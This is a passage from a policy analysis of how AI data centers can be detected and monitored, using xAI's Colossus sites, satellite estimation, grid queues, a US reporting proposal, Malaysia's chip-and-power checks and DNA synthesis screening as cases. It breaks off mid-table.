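xAI bought the site for Colossus 2 in March 2025 and began running machines there in January 2026, according to ServerNews. The data center is in Memphis, but its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, as Scientific American explains. Anyone who searched only Tennessee's air permits would have missed it.

For months, Mississippi also had no permit on file for xAI's turbines. State regulators wrote in July 2025 that they understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a trailer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The NAACP, a civil rights organization that is suing xAI, alleges that the company installed turbines between August and December 2025. In February 2026, it and other groups gave notice that they would sue over 27 turbines (Skidmore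 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*).

According to regulators' emails from July 2026, xAI was running 59 unpermitted turbines, twice as many as it had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). Either the earlier count was too low or the number had doubled in a few months, with no permit recording the increase as it happened.

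On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite images showed only enough cooling equipment for about 350 megawatts (3DTested), so the announcement overstated the site's working size nearly threefold.

Planning files can appear well before construction starts or some time after. In March 2026, the company applied to put up another building in Southaven, at a cost of $659 million. In July, it confirmed that it was building a data center called Minihard, apparently the same project. In October, it disclosed that Mississippi had accused its subsidiary of starting work at three sites before they had the required stormwater permit coverage. ServerNews reports that the state wanted fines of up to $25,000 a day, or about $6.1 million in total. That implies at least 244 days of unpermitted work across the three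 sites, an average of nearly three months each.

The TVA announced around 1 December 2026 that it had connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said the connection would provide almost a gigawatt, but Skidmore notes that the TVA didn't confirm the figure.

| Event | Date | Record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI negotiates for a Memphis site | March 2024 | Chamber announcement | 3 months |
| Colossus starts running | Around 1 September 2024 | Musk's post | Days |
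| Colossus starts running | Around 1 September 2024 | TVA power approval | 2 months |
| Generators run at Colossus | By January 2025 | County air permit | At least 6 months |
| xAI buys the Colossus 2 site | March 2025 | Chamber announcement | Less than a month |
| xAI installs turbines in Southaven | August to December 2025 | Notice of a lawsuit | 2 to 6 months |
| Colossus 2 starts running | January 2026 | Musk's post | Less than a month |
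| Colossus 2 starts running | January 2026 | TVA grid connection | More than 10 months |
| Company confirms another Southaven building | July 2026 | Building application | 4 months early |

### What the records can't show

Together, these records establish beyond reasonable doubt the location, approximate size and opening dates of the Memphis sites. They usually identify the owner too, but they contain almost no information about the computing done there.

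Musk says that the newest Southaven site, Gun Range, is for training AI and that its neighbor, Spam, is for running finished models. Both will use the same type of Nvidia system, so an outsider couldn't tell from permits or photographs which is which. SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic, Google and the AI company Reflection, according to ServerNews. A building could train Grok one month and serve another company's customers the next without a new permit. Finished buildings full of chips may also be idle, and Skidmore notes that it's unclear how much of the Memphis capacity is running and how much is still waiting for electricity.

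Behind-the-meter power, which a company generates on or next to its site and uses there, makes a data center's size harder to judge, as at Abilene. For most of 2026, a utility's meter would have shown little about Colossus 2. Air permits help partly, but they describe how much power the equipment could produce rather than how much the data center uses. By July, the Southaven plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, some of which may have been spare. A site with solar panels and batteries would leave fewer air-pollution records.

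Mississippi treated the turbines as mobile equipment, which removed even that source of information for a time. On 30 October 2026, a federal judge rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were exempt and allowed the NAACP's suit to continue. If other courts agree, developers will have to apply for permits before they start such plants, and the public will learn about them sooner, though only as a side effect of air pollution law.

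Subsidiaries can hide who owns a facility. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech LLC owns the Southaven plant, so a search of state files for "xAI" could return nothing. The lawsuit names both companies, but a developer that attracted less attention could hide the connection for much longer, especially if it leased its building from someone else.

Confidentiality agreements also limit what the public can learn. Utilities and local officials often sign them while a company is choosing a site, and utilities tend to keep a customer's power use private afterwards. Much of the public record in Memphis exists because residents objected to pollution and because Musk likes to announce his data centers. Outsiders would have learned less about a quieter company that built in a remote place and had a permit for every turbine.

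### Measuring a data center from above

Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, researchers distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They follow the site through repeated images as crews clear the land, build the roof and install equipment. Occasionally they use thermal images from drones to check whether a site is running.

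The main calculation starts from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat:

computing equipment's power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Researchers estimate a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and size of its fans. An overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights. Epoch multiplies the result by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most other companies to get the whole facility's power.

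Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each at a Google building in Omaha and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. At the standard conversion of 3 gallons per minute to 4,396 watts, that flow equals 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1 percent of Epoch's estimate.

Most estimates are less exact. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. In comparisons with other evidence, the predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Epoch believes that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for a building that size, because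 researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

These margins are narrow enough to test some company claims. If the January estimate of 350 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 had been half the true figure, the site would still have had only 700 megawatts, well short of the gigawatt Musk claimed.

*Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate for September 2026 of 1.29 gigawatts of computing equipment, 670,000 accelerators and $48.7 billion of capital across the whole Memphis campus, apparently including the first Colossus. The article is on an investment site, not a technical one, but its figures fit Epoch's published cost assumption of $38 billion per gigawatt. Allowing a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of 0.92 to 1.81 gigawatts.

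The actual margin may be smaller, because xAI disclosed the type and number of its chips. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* calls its estimates for the two Colossus sites more confident than most for that reason. The estimates also depend more on the company's honesty. SpaceX's figure was 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September. Multiplying 1.29 gigawatts of computing equipment by Epoch's usual ratio of 1.4 gives a total of 1.8 gigawatts, so SpaceX may have included cooling in its figure. It may also have counted machines that weren't running yet.

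Satellite tracking is good at finding giant campuses but worse at finding other sites. Epoch estimates that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The database is missing many sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site, or how much of it they use, because rental agreements are often secret.

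Other researchers can't easily repeat Epoch's analysis of satellite images, either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's public method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. A government that wanted to rely on such estimates would need to train its own analysts.

### The Texas queue

An application to connect to the grid is weak evidence that a data center will be built, though it could reveal one before construction. Power Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* reports that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was tracking requests for 474.7 gigawatts from large users in June 2026, including 420.8 gigawatts for data centers. By comparison, the grid's record demand is about 91 gigawatts.

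Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the queue in April, when it totaled 445.8 gigawatts.

| Stage in April 2026 | Gigawatts | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met the connection requirements | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to draw power, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Drawing power | 5.9 | 1.3% |

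Until mid-2026, a company could join ERCOT's large-load queue by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. An ERCOT official told its board that for many requests it had little more than the megawatts, the timing and a basic location (New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*). Some developers presumably filed the same project in several places to see which utility could serve it first. A regulator who counted each application as a future AI cluster would have greatly overestimated the number of clusters.

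ERCOT tried to remove speculative projects by studying the more advanced projects together, in a group called Batch Zero, and requiring a security deposit of $50,000 per megawatt. The deposit didn't work as well as ERCOT had hoped. An executive of the data center company Compass told state senators that speculators had offered the company more than 14 sites, totaling over 15 gigawatts, because they couldn't pay the deposits themselves. Some of the proposed sites were too small to hold the promised equipment. An executive of the power company NRG said the process had revealed a secondary market in queue positions.

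The screening excluded some serious projects too. Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, reports that 362 projects with 191.8 gigawatts entered Batch Zero, while 373 projects with more than 300 gigawatts did not. Compass had already put down $6.5 million in deposits for one of the excluded projects, an expansion, and blamed the exclusion on a delay at its transmission company. Being left out of Batch Zero therefore doesn't prove that a project was speculative, and some admitted projects may never be built.

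On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue and paused new grid approvals until the audit was complete. In September, he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for the projects. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November. The first data center permit after the freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

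### What large power users must reveal

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Abbott signed in June 2025, requires electricity users of 75 megawatts or more to show that they control their site, make financial commitments, and disclose large backup generators and any similar requests for service elsewhere in Texas. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, also planned to check equipment orders, construction contracts and end-user agreements for a sample of Batch Zero applicants. The end-user agreements could be valuable to an AI regulator because they may name the company that will use the computing.

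In the audit, ERCOT asks about ownership and controlling interests, tax benefits, water use, cooling technology and power sources. The published descriptions don't suggest that it asks what the chips will compute. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that projects that generate all their own power and stay off ERCOT's grid may avoid the audit. A developer that powered its site as xAI powered Colossus 2 in its early months might therefore not have to disclose any of this information to ERCOT.

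By 3 December, 95 percent of the projects had responded to the audit, but only six had indicated that they were open to publication, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT offered to publish counties instead of exact coordinates, and it doesn't plan to publish a list of the projects that refuse. State officials will therefore know far more than researchers who rely on public files.

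Federal regulators are also building records of large users, though their aim is to keep power reliable and costs fair. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for these users. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes the resulting proposals, which differ by region and cover deposits, cost recovery and on-site power. The TVA, which supplies Memphis, is not one of the six operators.

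PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, comes closest to keeping a list of large sites. Since 12 October 2026, utilities in its region have had to report large customers to a central registry, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. A later PJM proposal sets the threshold at 50 megawatts at a single location (The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*). Because utilities do the reporting, the registry doesn't depend on the data center's cooperation. But a steel mill and an AI cluster with the same demand would look much alike in it, and a utility may know only which company pays the bill.

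### Asking the owner

BIS published its proposal on 11 September 2024, about a week after Musk announced that Colossus was running. Under *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*, a company would report each quarter if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

- train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations
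- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, and network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

BIS would then send the company questions about its training runs, the security and ownership of its model weights, and its safety test results. The company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

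The proposed duty covered American companies and anyone else in the United States, whether or not they rented computing to others, so xAI could not have avoided it by owning its machines. Whether the first Colossus exceeded the cluster threshold depends on the number format, which the proposal didn't specify. A hundred thousand H100s fall just short of the threshold with 16-bit numbers but reach almost twice that threshold with 8-bit numbers. Colossus 2 would exceed it many times over in either format.

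A direct report could also have come before most of the public records. If the rule had applied in early 2024, xAI would have had to include its plan to be running by June in a report due in mid-April, before construction began and about seven weeks before the public announcement.

The legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defense and allows the government to inspect premises. Unlike the emergency powers behind the 2024 cloud proposal, it doesn't require a foreign threat or a foreign customer. Critics argued that Congress had never meant the Act to support permanent oversight of AI developers. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is only $10,000, although willful refusal can also bring up to a year in prison.

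BIS never finalized the proposal, which carried out an instruction in the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. The legal authority comes from the Defense Production Act rather than the order, so a later president could issue a new instruction as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant part of the Act.

An owner could still lie in its reports. Satellite images and power records would be a good check on whether a company had reported all its large clusters, because a gigawatt campus is hard to hide. Checking what the company said about a training run would take an inspection or a whistleblower, since the images and power records would be almost no help.

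The proposal would also have needed clearer rules for leased clusters, such as Anthropic's TPUs, because "coming into possession" might apply to both the chips' owner and the company renting them. If both reported the same cluster, BIS could compare their reports but would have to avoid counting the cluster twice.

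## Malaysia's plan to check chip imports against electricity use

Malaysia plans to make data centers declare how many accelerators they import and how much electricity they use. If a site declared 10,000 accelerators but used far too little power to run them all, officials could ask where the others had gone. The government mainly wants to know whether companies import American chips and then ship them elsewhere, as investigators suspect in the Megaspeed case. But the requirement would apply to data centers rather than to sellers of cloud services, so it could also cover a developer that runs its own machines.

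### What data centers would disclose

Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister of investment, trade and industry, announced the plan on 12 November 2026. Data centers would have to report their electricity use and the number of GPUs they bring in, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). The government also wants to know where each site is, who operates it and which hyperscalers are involved. By then, Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects, and 55 of them were running.

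Johari said that tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and re-exported them. But six days later he said that he had yet to see documents showing that any tenant had traded chips, and that investigators would look for evidence in customs manifests (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

The plan soon narrowed. Johari told a Malaysian newspaper in late November that data centers would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. The Digital Ministry, which is drafting the law, expects to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it, so the law will probably come too late to help data centers meet the US rule's licensing deadline of 17 February 2027.

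Officials currently have very little import data to check. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of importers, which Malaysia would use to set up a public registry and watch for onward shipments. The US government should soon have much of this information, because most new shipments to Malaysia now require either a license or, for American companies, a monthly report. Chips that arrived earlier will be harder to trace.

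Malaysia has reasons both to cooperate and to be careful. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries tolerating evasion of its rule could face import restrictions or stricter chip controls. But data centers made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has also said he won't accept conditions that keep Chinese companies from investing, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*.

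Even an honest data center operator may not know who uses the machines it houses. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a building owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If the report is right, YTL could have declared the location and electricity use, and Speedmatrix the chips, but Alibaba's name would have appeared only if the law required companies to name final users. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says colocation operators may have "limited visibility over the ultimate users", and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators anyway.

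### From megawatts to chips

To convert a site's electricity use into a number of accelerators, an official would divide it by the power that each accelerator needs, including its share of everything around it:

number of accelerators = site's power / (power per accelerator with server and network × cooling overhead)

Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 watts and its newer B200 at 1,000 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption to catch AI*. Including the rest of the server, Nvidia gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for eight H100s and about 14.3 kilowatts for eight B200s. The table adds an assumed 10 percent for networking and storage, then 30 percent for cooling and other overhead. The 30 percent is halfway between Epoch AI's usual figures for hyperscalers and for other companies.

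| Power per accelerator | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| With its share of the server | 1,275 W | 1,790 W |
| With networking and storage | 1,400 W | 1,970 W |
| With cooling and other overhead | 1,820 W | 2,560 W |
| **Accelerators in a 100-megawatt site** | **55,000** | **39,000** |

Using only the chips' rated power would give 143,000 H100s or 100,000 B200s, more than twice as many. The Abilene campus offers a rough check on the fuller calculation. Its computing equipment can draw 824 megawatts for about 400,000 chips of the B200's generation. That is 2,060 watts per chip before cooling, within 5 percent of the table's 1,970.

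### A frontier cluster and a small breach

The same figures can be used to calculate the power of two clusters that matter to regulators. The first is just large enough to exceed the US rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The second performs 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 34 percent utilization.

| Cluster | H100s | Site power | B200s | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | 1.4 MW | 334 | 0.85 MW |
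| 10²⁶ operations in 100 days | 34,000 | 62 MW | 15,100 | 39 MW |

The smaller H100 cluster draws about 1.1 megawatts before cooling, so one megawatt is a fair rule of thumb for the US threshold. The larger cluster draws about 45 times as much.

A cluster of the larger kind is easy to spot in power records. The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026) reports that Malaysia expects electricity demand of 22.5 gigawatts in 2027, with data centers accounting for 11 percent of its power use. Data centers would therefore use roughly 2.5 gigawatts in total, and a single 62-megawatt cluster would use about one-fortieth of that. An official could list the few dozen sites that use this much and ask each operator what it runs.

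Power records are even more useful for ruling sites out. A 10-megawatt site full of B200s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁶ operations. A regulator looking for frontier training could ignore such a site, but would need to update the calculation for each new generation of chips.

A cluster at the US threshold, 758 H100s, would account for 1.4 percent of the electricity at a 100-megawatt site, less than the site's use might vary with the weather. Even a cluster of 2,048 chips, like the one that trained DeepSeek's V3 model, would draw less than 4 megawatts.

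A larger breach might not show up either, because the US rule depends on who uses the chips. Suppose a Malaysian data center declared 30,000 H100s, installed all of them and rented them to a Chinese company without a license. Its electricity use would still match its declaration.

The comparison is better suited to finding large numbers of missing chips. Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that would be 120,000 chips, which would need about 220 megawatts. If a company declared that many chips in Malaysia but shipped most of them abroad, its metered electricity use would be far below what the declared chips would need, even with a generous allowance for error.

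### When the numbers don't match

Chips rarely use their full rated power, so a data center that has all its chips will often appear from its electricity use to be missing some. A tenant with 10,000 H100s should need about 18 megawatts at full load. If its machines never exceeded 79 percent of that, as in one set of measurements of machines serving users, it would appear to be missing 2,100 chips. That gap is large enough to hide the loss of nearly three clusters at the US threshold.

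Cooling adds more uncertainty. A 100-megawatt site could hold 59,000 H100s if cooling and other overhead added 20 percent, but only 51,000 if they added 40 percent. The difference is about 8,500 chips, or eleven times the number needed to exceed the US threshold. Officials could reduce this error by asking how much electricity the computing equipment alone uses.

New chips make electricity use a less reliable guide to computing. For the same electricity, a B200 can do about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations as an H100. A developer that replaced its H100s with B200s could train a larger model in the same time without using more power. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers also roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. An official would need to know which chips a site has, not just how many. Tom's Hardware reports that Johari hasn't said whether data centers would have to declare chip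 models or serial numbers, and argues that reliable checks would require physical inventories or some way to track individual chips.

Reserved power is also a poor measure of how many chips are in the country. By August 2026, Malaysian data center projects had approval for 12.3 gigawatts, although the government expects their demand to reach only 8.39 gigawatts by 2030 (The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026)). The approved figure is about five times the sector's expected use in 2027. Even after import, chips may sit in boxes for months while builders finish a hall.

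The government plans to charge operators for capacity they reserve but don't use, according to The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026). An operator that booked 100 megawatts and used 50 would also pay for the other 50. This should discourage companies from booking power years in advance, which would make reservations a better guide to real plans. Tom's Hardware suggests it would also discourage smuggling. That effect is probably small, because the operator gets the bill, and the smuggler may be a tenant that pays it only if the lease requires it.

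A more serious problem is that the narrowed plan would have data centers declare only the chips that US export controls cover, while a meter measures everything in a building. If a company shipped out 5,000 H100s and filled the space with Chinese accelerators or ordinary servers, its electricity use could still match its declaration. An honest data center that used both kinds of hardware would use more power than its declared chips would account for. To make the comparison work, officials would need to know at least the total power of the undeclared equipment, preferably for each tenant.

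A smuggler could also waste electricity on purpose to hide missing chips. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, replacing the power use of 1,000 missing H100s would cost about $1.6 million a year. The chips would have cost $40 million at $40,000 each, so the deception might well be worth the money. An inspector could easily catch it by counting the machines.

Training is hard to detect from total electricity use at sites that also serve users, even when everyone tells the truth. A 100-megawatt site that used 30 megawatts for training on H100s and the rest to answer users' questions could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 207 days. Its total electricity use would look the same as if it had trained nothing.

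### What load patterns add

More frequent electricity readings could help distinguish training from serving users, because power use swings sharply when the chips in a training run pause and resume together. Machines that serve users draw more power when they process a question than when they generate the answer, but these variations mostly cancel out because thousands of separate requests overlap.

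In 2024, Microsoft researchers led by Pratyush Patel published measurements of this difference from the company's own clusters. Power use in a training cluster changed by as much as 37.5 percent of its power capacity within two seconds, compared with 9 percent in a cluster that served users. The training cluster peaked at 97 percent of capacity, and the serving cluster at 79 percent. Meta reported a similar pattern that year in its paper on the Llama 3 models. When tens of thousands of its GPUs paused or resumed together, the data center's power use could change by tens of megawatts almost instantly.

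At Microsoft's rate, the computing equipment in the 62-megawatt cluster could swing by about 18 megawatts in two seconds, which would be obvious in detailed readings even at a much larger site. The cluster at the US threshold would swing by only 0.4 megawatts, which other activity in a 100-megawatt building could easily hide.

Ordinary electricity bills would show neither swing, because utilities usually average a large customer's demand over 15 or 30 minutes. These averages can still show whether electricity use rises and falls with people's waking hours, as it often does at sites that serve a single region. A long training run keeps drawing power through the night. However, a flat line is weak evidence of training, because a site in Malaysia may serve users in many time zones, and a developer may run experiments while its users are asleep.

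Second-by-second readings would be more informative, but Malaysia has announced no plan to collect them. They would also become less useful if developers smoothed out the swings in power use with batteries or ran meaningless calculations on idle chips. Changes in training methods also make the readings harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the work resembles serving users. A classifier based on the measurements from 2024 might misclassify such a run as a busy chatbot.

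### Energy reporting in the EU and Singapore

The EU already makes data centers report their energy use. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a more detailed regulation of 2024, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must send data to a European database every year. The first reports were due in September 2024. Sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt, but data centers that a company uses only for itself are not. An AI developer with its own data center in France would have to report even though it has no cloud provider or customers.

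Each report identifies the data center's owner, operator and location. It gives the total electricity use and the computing equipment's share, which removes much of the uncertainty about cooling. It also covers water, waste heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and the amount of data entering and leaving the site.

The traffic figures could be useful for finding training runs, which exchange little data with the outside world. A regulator might start with sites that use hundreds of gigawatt-hours a year but have very little traffic. A training site that also served users would be harder to spot, and annual totals could hide a run that lasted only a few weeks. The figure for server capacity is less helpful because it relies on a test designed for general-purpose servers rather than accelerators. The EU doesn't ask for the number of GPUs or the names of tenants.

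The European Commission can see individual data centers' reports, and national governments can see those for sites in their own countries. The public sees only national and EU-wide totals, because the rules treat the individual figures as commercially confidential. An AI regulator would therefore need legal permission to use records that officials collected for energy policy.

Singapore has chosen to license data centers. Its Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 to make large sites more resilient and energy-efficient (The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*). Data centers with at least 3 megawatts of computing equipment will have to meet efficiency requirements and record their performance, according to The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback, pledges to streamline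 implementation*. Those with at least 10 megawatts must also manage security risks and report certain incidents. A separate building with just enough H100s to exceed the US threshold would fall below both of Singapore's thresholds but above the EU's, which is 500 kilowatts.

Malaysia still has to decide who may see its data. Royce Tan first wants a secure, confidential reporting system, so that officials can find the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets (The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026)). The public registry that Johari described would let journalists and researchers compare the declarations with satellite images and construction permits, but operators would have more reason to resist it. Malaysia could compromise by publishing each site's location, operator and total power while keeping its chips and tenants confidential.

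## DNA synthesis screening and the machines that let laboratories make their own

Companies that make DNA to order began screening under government guidance about a decade before the United States planned identity checks for cloud customers. Their screening misses laboratories that buy a machine and make the DNA themselves, just as cloud checks would miss developers that train AI in their own facilities. American and British officials have therefore asked the makers of these machines to do some of the screening.

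### Ordering DNA from a company

A biologist who needs a particular stretch of DNA can send its sequence to a company as a text file, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes that suppliers usually compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

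A DNA company therefore has much better information than a cloud company, because the order describes the product exactly.

Many DNA companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing one, so a competitor that skips it may win the business. The US government's first guidance, in 2010, was voluntary too, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

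It isn't clear how many companies screen. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the "vast majority" do. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a 2030 goal of having more than 80 percent of companies that sell DNA or synthesizers screen both orders and customers. The two could be consistent if the major companies screen and many small ones don't.

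A benchtop synthesizer is a machine that fits on a laboratory bench and makes DNA from a sequence the user enters. The laboratory doesn't order the DNA from a company, so nobody outside the laboratory checks the sequence unless the machine is designed to submit it for screening.

### What governments asked of device makers

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took up the problem in October 2023, when it revised its guidance. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), the official notice, describes benchtop equipment as increasingly common. In the guidance itself, HHS (2023) recommended standards for device makers as well as for companies that sell DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and HHS's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations* (2023) describe what device makers should do:

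- verify the buyer and its institution, including whether the institution will keep the machine away from illegitimate users
- make the device check each sequence before producing it
- track legitimate use of the machine, including when it passes to a new user
- sell proprietary reagents, the chemicals that the machine uses up, only to legitimate customers

The guidance was voluntary. On 29 April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) gave it some force by releasing the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which put pressure on sellers through their customers. Anyone who received federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop devices from suppliers that followed the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Device makers also had to declare that they followed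 the framework, report suspicious orders and protect their systems against hackers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024).

The framework, like the proposed reports on foreign AI training, came from Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. On 5 May 2025, he signed Executive Order 14292, which required OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

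It took 18 months. In June 2026, US Senator Ossoff (2026) complained to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that after more than 400 days it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. The old framework was due to become stricter on 13 October, when companies would have to judge sequences by what they do as well as what they resemble. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised instructions had not appeared.

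Britain also chose guidance over legislation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets "baseline expectations" for everyone who provides, uses or transfers synthetic DNA or the benchtop equipment that makes it. Because the guidance covers transfers, a laboratory that sells a used machine also has responsibilities.

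### The US policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, summarizes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems instead of relying on companies' assurances.

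The biggest change for device makers is that the machine must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized. It may work offline only in limited circumstances, under conditions NIST has verified. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Biologists have welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays interviews from the journal *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new synthesizers, although many older ones are in use. The policy encourages makers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about customers who divide their orders among several suppliers, much as a developer could divide its training among several clouds. Drew Endy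 of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

NSTM-6 also leaves out privately funded laboratories. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federal grantees. Senator Tom Cotton, who also introduced the Chip Security Act, introduced the Senate bill on 29 January 2026 (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). That bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would direct the Commerce Secretary to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to people in the United States, and it explicitly includes resellers and benchtop synthesizers. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and NTI is aiming for a combined bill in the next Congress.

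Other jurisdictions are considering similar laws. California's AB 1864 would require screening in the state, and the European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology proposal, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group.

The policy on DNA synthesis screening recovered after Order 14110 was revoked, while the proposal for cloud companies stalled. Industry support probably helped the DNA policy, whereas the cloud proposal met industry objections. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the DNA policy's momentum to support from both parties, biosecurity incidents and companies that want binding rules. DNA companies that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to do the same. The DNA policy was also easier to revive because a government can attach conditions to its own grants without a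 new law.

### Checks at sale, in use and at resale

These policies contain three kinds of check. A check at sale identifies the buyer. A check in use examines each job before the machine performs it. A check at resale identifies who has the machine after the first owner gives it up. The table compares the checks on synthesizers and accelerators at the end of 2026.

| Check | Benchtop synthesizers in the US | Accelerators in the US | American accelerators abroad |
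|---|---|---|---|
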